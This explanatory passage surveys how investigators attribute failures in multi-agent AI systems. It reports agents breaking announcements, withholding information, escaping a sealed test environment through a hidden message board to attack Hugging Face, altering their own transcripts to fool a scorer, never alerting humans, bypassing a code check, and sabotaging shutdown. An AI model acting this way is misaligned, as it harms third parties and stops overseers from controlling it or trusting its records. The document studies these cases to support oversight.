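Models also varied a lot between games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. It broke 61.9 per cent in a game where at least one agent had to volunteer to give up some reward, or everyone would lose. GPT-5.2 also broke announcements in the volunteering game, but only 4.5 per cent of those breaks were in its plan. Usually it announced what it had planned and then did something else, perhaps because of what the others had announced. An investigator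 with only the message and the action couldn't distinguish this from a planned deception.

The private plan is itself stated reasoning, so Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation. Their design may also strengthen the link between plan and action, because the prompt for the final choice included the agent's plan. They warn against using their percentages to estimate deception outside the conditions they tested.

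The same announcement could also affect different models differently. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the restaurant game, it averaged 0.02 points and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent behaved as if the others' announcements were commitments, while the Claude agents behaved as if no announcement was binding. So an investigator can't assume that one model understood a message the way another would.

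A message can leave out much of what its sender knows. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran simulated markets in which three agents with private clues traded a contract whose value depended on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some agents could post public comments, and they also wrote private notes to use in later rounds. In 99 per cent of markets, the agents on average held back information, with public comments that were significantly shorter than their private text and differed from it in meaning. Part of this gap may be ordinary brevity, since a note to oneself often has to contain more than a public comment.

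The timing of the comments was also misleading. The agents were more likely to reveal their clues in rounds 3, 6 and 9, including rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, when they still had trades to make. Galanis concludes that they weren't planning ahead. But someone reading the messages from a single three-round market could easily have thought the agents were deliberately withholding their clues until the last round, when revealing them could no longer hurt their trading.

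*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) compared messages with actions in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then submit orders to their armies and fleets. One instance of GPT-4o picked out promises in a model's messages, and another checked them against that model's next orders. Among the four models tested, the average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. The models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another unit, but 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral.

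The researchers call these broken promises betrayals. But they found that models in general often wrote invalid support orders, so some of the betrayals may have been failed attempts to keep a promise. The sample was small, with eight games per model, and the AI judges agreed on only 84 per cent of the messages in a reliability check.

Messages can also mislead without containing a lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. A language model classed 91.2 per cent of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and only 2.2 per cent as outright falsehoods. An investigator who only checked messages for false statements would have missed nearly all of the deception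 in these games. All the players used Llama 3.2, an old model, so the proportions may differ for current ones.

### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of agents fails at a task, it may not be obvious from a long conversation log which agent was at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When dataset to test whether a language model can identify the responsible agent from such a log. The dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts labelled the agent at fault and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led the team to succeed. They spent about 84 hours in total on the labelling and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

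In the main tests, GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it received the whole log at once, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. It found the decisive step most often when it received the log one step at a time, but with only 14.2 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would score about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps the methods almost never found the right step.

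Missing evidence explains part of this. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21 per cent of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that also includes each agent's inputs and the system's design. The table gives results for a method that searches these records without rerunning anything.

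| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and the correct answer to the task | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Correct answer, but no inputs or system information | 54% | 17% |

Investigators often don't have the correct answer, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so the middle row is probably the most realistic. Losing inputs and system information had a particularly large effect on finding the step. It is hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake without knowing what it had been told.

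The two datasets also define responsibility differently, so an auditor could reach different verdicts from the same log. Suppose a research agent reports a wrong population figure and a checking agent approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the research agent is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Under TraceElephant's definition, the checking agent is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

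*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure always has a single decisive step. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to start by searching the web, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code. The paper argues that models did badly on earlier tests mainly because those tests accepted only one answer. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model, its range of explanations closely matched the experts' views. This makes the models look better, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to name one agent.

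Sometimes no single agent is at fault. If a developer gives two agents contradictory instructions, the agent that acts last may look responsible for a failure that the developer caused. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), problems with system specification made up about 42 per cent, problems between agents 37 per cent, and poor checking of results 21 per cent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone won't prevent all of these failures.

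*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists types of failure between agents, including ignoring another agent's input and withholding relevant information. A message log can help an investigator find ignored input, because it contains both the input and whatever the recipient wrote next. Withheld information doesn't appear in the log, so the investigator also needs the sender's prompt to find out what the sender could have passed on. One failure can involve several of these problems, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure.

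Messages between agents are harder to investigate when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise only when agents have separate owners or private information, such as agents never discovering what another agent can do. After such a failure, each company may have only its own agent's prompts and logs, and an investigator may have to reconstruct the exchange from one side.

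### What the error rates mean for an auditor

If an auditor who knew the correct answers to the tasks ran TraceElephant's best log-reading method on 100 failures and accepted every verdict, about 34 verdicts would blame the wrong agent and about 70 would point to the wrong step. The method is far too unreliable for deciding who should pay compensation, but it could help the auditor decide where to start reading. In Who&When, the method that read the whole log came within five steps of the decisive step 43.1 per cent of the time on logs from one complex system.

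The methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the same system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often, although they were often wrong about individual cases. A company could use such totals to decide which agent to improve first, but not to show that this agent caused a particular failure.

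These error rates may not apply to a serious incident. The tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. But the agents in the logs were working on ordinary questions and coding tasks and had no apparent reason to hide their mistakes. Attribution would probably be harder if an agent had written messages to mislead other agents.

### What messages show best

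Messages are most useful for questions about the exchange itself. Together with the stored prompts, they can establish what one agent asked another to do, how a group divided its work, what information the agents shared, and what each had been told before it acted.

Suppose a company wants to clear out old customer records. A planning agent asks an export agent to copy the records to an archive. The export agent replies that the copy failed because the disk was full. The planning agent then writes to a third agent, "The export is done. Delete the old records." The third agent deletes them, and the company loses the data.

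Someone reading only the action log would attribute the deletion to the third agent, because it issued the command. The messages show that the planning agent had requested the deletion and had told the third agent that a copy existed. They also show that the export agent was supposed to make the copy and had reported that it failed to do so. If the third agent couldn't see the archive, it had no easy way to discover the error.

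It is less clear whether the planning agent knew that the export had failed. The channel's record shows that the failure report arrived before the planning agent requested the deletion, but the harness may have dropped the report from the agent's prompt. An investigator can check this in the stored prompt for that step. If the report is missing, the agent may have assumed that the export had worked. If the report is there, the agent had the correct information and wrote the opposite, and the messages don't explain why.

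## How investigators combined the records in the Hugging Face incident

The archive example involved three agents and a few messages. In July 2026, a real incident left more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They discovered they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all their environments could reach. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company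 that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its systems using newly discovered flaws and login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, copied private data, and lost their access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the records at its offices for six days, spread over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The paper was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

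### The message board and the transcripts

The agents wrote their messages as folder names in Artifactory, so the messages were preserved in the package store. On 20 July, OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store, about 20 million files and folders. Agents normally began a message with the letters "zz", and about 1.2 million entries had names that began this way. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the length limit. The investigators reassembled them and counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, with a few thousand more that they couldn't classify. They also checked the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of deliberate communication.

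By the time OpenAI made this copy, some agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran Artifactory, so they might have been able to change the messages. The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages, and every attempt they found had failed. But they had no transcripts of the later break-in at OpenAI, so they couldn't rule out a successful attempt.

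The transcripts contained the agents' raw chains of thought, which made them much more useful than summaries. The first batches, about 285 transcripts in total, came from OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Because this kind of search finds agents by the words they used, it can easily miss an agent that planned the work or gave advice and left the break-in to others.

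For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This simpler rule produced 1,196 transcripts, many of which the investigators hadn't seen before.

### Tracing messages to test for missing transcripts

An investigator who receives a set of transcripts can't tell from the set alone what is missing. Wijk and colleagues used the message board to check for missing transcripts. If the set was complete, it should contain the tool call that posted each message on the board.

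The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, leaving out file fragments, and had AI agents search for the source of each one. During the second visit, when the investigators had only the 285 transcripts, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The search found the sources of three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them, which meant the investigators had been trying to explain the attack with well under half of the evidence.

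They repeated the test on the larger set during the third visit. This time the search found the exact tool call for 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more, which left one message without an author. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because one message from an automated script fits two categories.)

The investigators conclude that the agents in the larger set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. The sample supports this fairly well, because if the true share were exactly 95 per cent, a random sample of 100 would contain 99 or more traceable messages only about 4 per cent of the time.

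Even for the right agents, the transcripts were incomplete. Some stopped early, and others had gaps where an agent's environment had reset to an earlier state. The investigators therefore estimate that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The test also did not cover other channels. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, but that estimate excludes outside services, which agents used to exchange some files.

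The additional transcripts added detail and changed the findings. In the earlier visits, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually part of the names of two agents, one that had started the board and another that handed out much of the work. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators also learned that a name on the board usually belonged to the same agent throughout, which they had previously doubted. They found that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

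### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times so they could put the actions of hundreds of agents in order.

An agent sometimes comes across the real time during its work, for example when it asks the computer for the date or receives a fresh reply from a website. Software searched the transcripts for such moments and used them as fixed points. It then spread the entries between two fixed points evenly over the time between them. If entry *n*₁ has the known time *t*₁ and entry *n*₂ has the known time *t*₂, the estimate for an entry *n* between them is:

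*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

Suppose entry 200 happened at 10:00 and entry 260 at 10:30. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the estimate is 10:10. This method assumes that every entry took the same amount of time. If entry 201 was a command that ran for 25 minutes, entry 220 would have happened at about 10:27.

To measure the error, the investigators removed one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the real value. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90 per cent of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The fixed points among them were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

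These figures make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because fixed points tend to cluster and the test could measure errors only near them. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The investigators expect similar errors in stretches with few fixed points and near the start or end of a transcript.

An error of 12 seconds hardly affects a chart of hourly activity, but it can change which agent appears to have done something first. One estimate placed an agent's tampering with its transcript before the message board existed, which would have been unusually early. The investigators think it more likely that the transcript was out of order, that the estimate was far off, or that the agent hadn't tampered at all.

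### What the messages showed

The board is the best evidence that the agents worked together. It records requests for help, offers, assignments and thousands of replies addressed to particular agents. The investigators estimate that the second PHASEONE agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and that its share fell from around 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. They also traced the assignments received by 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine of the 30 had at some point worked on something that came from this agent, directly or through others.

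Messages also help explain why the attack grew suddenly. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to use it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. They were all copies of two models with similar tasks, so some similarity in behaviour would be expected even without messages. But the timing and the agents' reuse of the posted method make it hard to believe that they acted independently.

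Many messages made little sense by themselves. In the first one on the board, an agent asked for ideas about a problem with "no consumer". The phrase meant that the program threw away the output of the faulty code, so the flaw couldn't reveal the flag, but a reader can learn this only from that agent's chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues therefore matched important messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

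In one case, matching the records let investigators see both sides of a decision. An agent had found email credentials on a hacked machine and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked on the message board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access) and vetoed it. The first agent then wrote in its chain of thought that the veto was clear and it should not send the email. The message board shows the question and the answer, but only the two chains of thought show that the veto was based on ethical concerns and that the first agent accepted it. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email was the same one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

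The investigators' software identified about 110,000 apparently distinct messages in the transcripts, but the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. Some of the extra messages were duplicates that the software had failed to match. The investigators think a larger share were posts that agents had tried and failed to make, for instance because they were too long. These failed posts appear in the transcripts but not on the board, so the board is the better source for counting what agents could have read.

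### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents' logged actions are puzzling. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting it. Instead, the agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer and then attacked another company.

Chains of thought show that agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts, to check that they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. An agent that had already seen the calculated flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to notice. The agents therefore wanted information about how the scorer worked, and they hoped that Hugging Face had some. They were wrong about the scorer, but their belief explains actions that otherwise look pointless.

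To measure how common this motive was, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new participants. The AI readers could assign several motives to each agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
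| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues warn that these classifications may contain errors, because they didn't have time to inspect them closely. The figures in the first two rows are also too close to show which motive mattered more. But when the AI readers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for around 60 per cent of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent.

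OpenAI instead describes the agents mainly as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "solution". The agents could calculate the flag, so they didn't need to steal it. But an agent that expected a scorer to read its transcript would also want a convincing method of getting the flag, and it might find one in a record of another agent's successful attempt. The record might also show how the scorer had judged that attempt. An agent that downloaded it could have wanted the method, the scoring information or both, and the investigators concede that these motives were often ambiguous.

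Other evidence supports the role of the impossible tasks and does not depend on the agents' stated reasons. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, compared with the roughly 22 per cent expected if a task's difficulty had no bearing on whether an agent used the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use it.

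The agents admitted many times in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The tool calls can support the finding that no agent raised the alarm, because they record actions. The finding that hardly any agents thought of doing so is weaker, since an agent may consider an option without writing it down.

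### Records that misled

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, agents had altered the record of a tool call to show a false command or result. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents had developed the method to deceive the scorer they expected, and they discussed it freely in their chains of thought and on the board. Investigators would normally use the action log to check an agent's stated reasoning, but here the reasoning and messages helped to expose false entries in the log.

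The investigators' search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so the true number is probably higher. They can't rule out more extensive alterations that left no trace, but they consider these unlikely because they found no attempts of intermediate sophistication, which they would expect to see between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The 96 altered transcripts are hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but Wijk and colleagues had guessed that a scorer would use transcripts like the ones they received. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

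The names on the board could also be wrong. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures helped only if somebody checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

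Some false descriptions ended up in Hugging Face's own records. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and labelled it "isolated diagnostics". Another agent's malicious file had the description "standalone metadata test". To someone skimming the repository's history, these would have looked like routine maintenance.

When an agent's environment was reset to an earlier state, the agent lost its memory of everything after that point, and that part of its transcript disappeared, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had lost its memory and transcript of sending them in this way. Its chain of thought mentions finding messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. If an investigator had asked whether it wrote them, the best honest answer would have been "I don't remember", and its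 transcript would have had no record of it sending them either.

One of the sampled messages appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended, because a script the agent had started was still posting. Agents deliberately set up other scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. The investigators found 351 messages that looked like such reports. They think most were false alarms that agents triggered by accident while testing the scripts, but a false alarm could look identical to a real report on the board.

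### A model from the attack as the reader

Nobody could have read all of this in the time available. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would total 2.6 billion, and a person reading at normal speed for eight hours a day would need more than 40 years to finish. Wijk and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

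The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or evading security checks. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up the results. The investigators then checked what they could by hand.

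The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. An early search for deception missed the altered tool calls. Results also depended on how the investigators defined the behaviour. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 per cent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The figure was around 50 per cent under looser definitions that included some other ways of deceiving the scorer.

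GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which is more worrying for the findings on motive. Its write-up of the malicious change labelled "isolated diagnostics" didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first account may have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board and perhaps, as far as the agent knew, from the repository's owner.

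GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they say they can't rule it out and aren't confident they would have noticed. The risk is lower for findings that a person can check directly, such as whether a particular tool call posted a particular message. It is higher for a statement that agents "rarely" thought about deceiving humans, which depends on everything the AI reader left out. A reader from a different developer might have been less likely to favour the agents, though it could have made the same kinds of mistake.

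There was also too much material for the investigators to review in full. They decoded 4,489 of the files on the board but ran or inspected far fewer. They didn't have time to read much of the output of several of the twelve searches.

### Redactions and the terms of access

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only thirty, to protect its intellectual property, and they paraphrased others. Curly brackets mark the paraphrases, and angle brackets inside them mark places where the investigators weren't sure what the agent meant. This marking is candid, but a paraphrase contains an interpretation, and an outsider who doubts the investigators' reading of a motive can't check a paraphrase against the agent's own words.

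OpenAI also redacted details such as the size of agents' budgets, the number of resets and parts of the training process for the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators could read the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises, but they wrote and revised much of their report elsewhere, where they couldn't look things up. They admit that they lost track of which agent had written one passage of reasoning, and that they pieced together one message from two fragments without being sure the fragments belonged together. In another case, an agent's chain of thought ends with a decision to sacrifice its own run for the group, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did so.

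OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Agents had used improvised message boards since May, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They also couldn't question the internal research model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

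Critics thought these terms far too restrictive. They said that three people couldn't properly investigate an incident of this size in a few days, and that the scope excluded the origins of the behaviour. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation can redact the results and decide whether to invite the investigators again. One suggestion was a law requiring AI companies to give outside investigators the kind of access that transport accident investigators have.

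Wijk and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this problem in their report. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also say OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when they asked. The message-tracing test partly supports this, since OpenAI repeated the test, confirmed that most of the evidence was missing, and then provided it. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the gap, it could have stopped after the second visit, because the investigators had no power to insist.

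### Comparison with OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts

OpenAI's report lists key events to the minute, so readers can compare them with the investigators' times. All times are in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main message board begins, 8 July | About 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Hugging Face server discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
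| Agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The last three pairs agree closely. This is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because both accounts relied on OpenAI's data, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. For the second event, however, the investigators mention two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14.

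The seven-hour gap in the first row is probably there because the two accounts define a message differently. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agent that started the board discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, made some as tests, and posted its first message to other agents about seven hours later. That would put the first test at about 16:00, when OpenAI records the first "message board write". A server log shows an agent creating a folder in both cases, but the chain of thought shows that the agent was experimenting the first time and asking for help the second.

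Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its own systems, independently of OpenAI, and published an account before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's records were good evidence of what had happened to its servers but weak evidence of who was responsible, as records of an action's effects usually are.

According to OpenAI, the two companies made the connection after its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, but all three were very unlikely to be a coincidence.

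However, OpenAI reports that the agents also got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle its datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. That access could have let them interfere with some of Hugging Face's logs as well, so even these records needed checking against others.

Investigators could make one such check at the end of the attack. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In the transcripts, agents begin to run into errors and invalid credentials at that time, and in their chains of thought they guess at causes such as maintenance or an overloaded server. One agent considered whether it still needed to tell the others, then posted on the board that a Hugging Face token had stopped working.

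## Testing a proposed reason by rerunning the agent

OpenAI disagreed with Wijk and colleagues about whether the agents in the July attack mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or information about the scorer. If the agents' instructions had said that the scorer checks only the flag and never reads transcripts, an agent worried about the scorer should have submitted the flag it had calculated. An agent that wanted a solution for some other reason might have attacked Hugging Face anyway.

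Asking why an agent did something is largely asking what it would have done if something had been different. Logs, chains of thought and messages all come from the one actual run, so they aren't enough to show this on their own. But investigators can often put a copy of the model back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it acts the same way again.

An agent's reason for an action affects what the developer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on this kind of investigation, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for a person's approval may be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter.

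### How to run the test

An investigator first needs a proposed reason, and the chain of thought is usually the best place to find one. The test then has five steps:

1. Restore the state before the act, including the prompt, the files, the tools and the version of the model.
2. Run the agent from there many times without changing anything, to find out how often it repeats the act.
3. Change one thing, such as an instruction, a message from another agent or a sentence of reasoning.
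4. Run the agent the same number of times with the change.
5. Compare how often the act occurs in the two sets of runs.

The result depends heavily on where the rerun starts. If the investigator restarts a coding agent just after it has written "I'll change the test", it will probably change the test almost every time, whatever led it to that plan. Some runs restarted from the user's first request may never reach the failing test. For a long run, the essay suggests restarting from several points to find the turn after which the act becomes likely.

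Removing one possible reason at a time can mislead an investigator when either reason would have been enough. In the invented example earlier, an agent deleted a folder of backups when the disk was nearly full and a web page contained hidden text telling it to delete them. If either condition would have been enough, the agent will still delete the backups when only the hidden text is removed or only disk space is freed. An investigator who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that neither condition mattered, so a third set of runs should remove both. Changing exactly one thing is also difficult. The essay also warns that the agent may still find the removed information elsewhere, and that a change may alter something besides its target.

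### A worked example

The coding agent that changed an expected value from 107 to 100 wrote beforehand that the value "looks out of date". To test this reason, an investigator restores the project and adds a note to the test file: "Tax rate checked this week: 7 per cent. 107 is correct." If the agent edited the test because it thought the value was out of date, it should do so less often with the note. Here are some invented results:

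| Version of the test file | Runs | Runs with an edited test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| With the note | 50 | 24 | 48% |

The difference is 12 percentage points, but some of it could be luck. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two identical sets of runs would also give different counts. With shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n* runs in each set, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is:

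(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

This gives an interval of 12 ± 19 points, or −7 to 31. The note might have made a large difference, made no difference, or slightly increased the edits. If the investigator ran each version 500 times and got the same shares, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 18 points, and the investigator could be almost certain that the note had an effect.

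Even then, the agent edits the test in 48 per cent of runs after reading that the value is correct, so its stated reason can't be the whole explanation. The note may also have helped the agent find the bug in the program by mentioning the tax rate. The investigator could check this by counting how often the agent fixes the program, and by trying a note that mentions the tax rate without confirming the value.

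Researchers used a similar test on a real model, Kimi K2 Thinking. They asked it to set up an automatic check on some code and then save a small file. The project already contained many errors, so the check blocked the file until the agent fixed them. In 13 per cent of runs, the agent bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work it would be to fix the errors.

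If the agent took the shortcut to avoid work, it should do so less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. They also considered whether the model had mistakenly thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, but when they asked it what someone else should do in that situation, it never advised leaving them alone. Finally, they let the agent choose how thoroughly a reviewer would check its work, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut. The essay concludes that the model was lazy but gave no substantial sign of knowingly acting against the developer. It adds that the last test might have found nothing for other reasons, such as the model recognising it as a test.

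### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple mathematics problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When they added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

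Some early critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed itself to be shut down couldn't finish the problems. Palisade therefore tried four clearer prompts. In the most forceful one, Palisade wrote that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". The clearer prompts reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's models often continued it. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs despite instructions to allow shutdown before finishing the task.

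Schlatter and colleagues also looked for a survival motive by adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again if the computer shut down. Every model they tested this way resisted shutdown substantially more often. They found the result hard to interpret because the warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

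In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind investigated the same behaviour, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Palisade published its clearer prompts while they were still preparing their analysis, so those prompts were a response to earlier critics. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version, the agent requested problems one at a time and had to submit all the answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut it down, so complying meant making that request and losing the chance to submit its answers.

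They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Share of runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the agent submits its answers | 100% |

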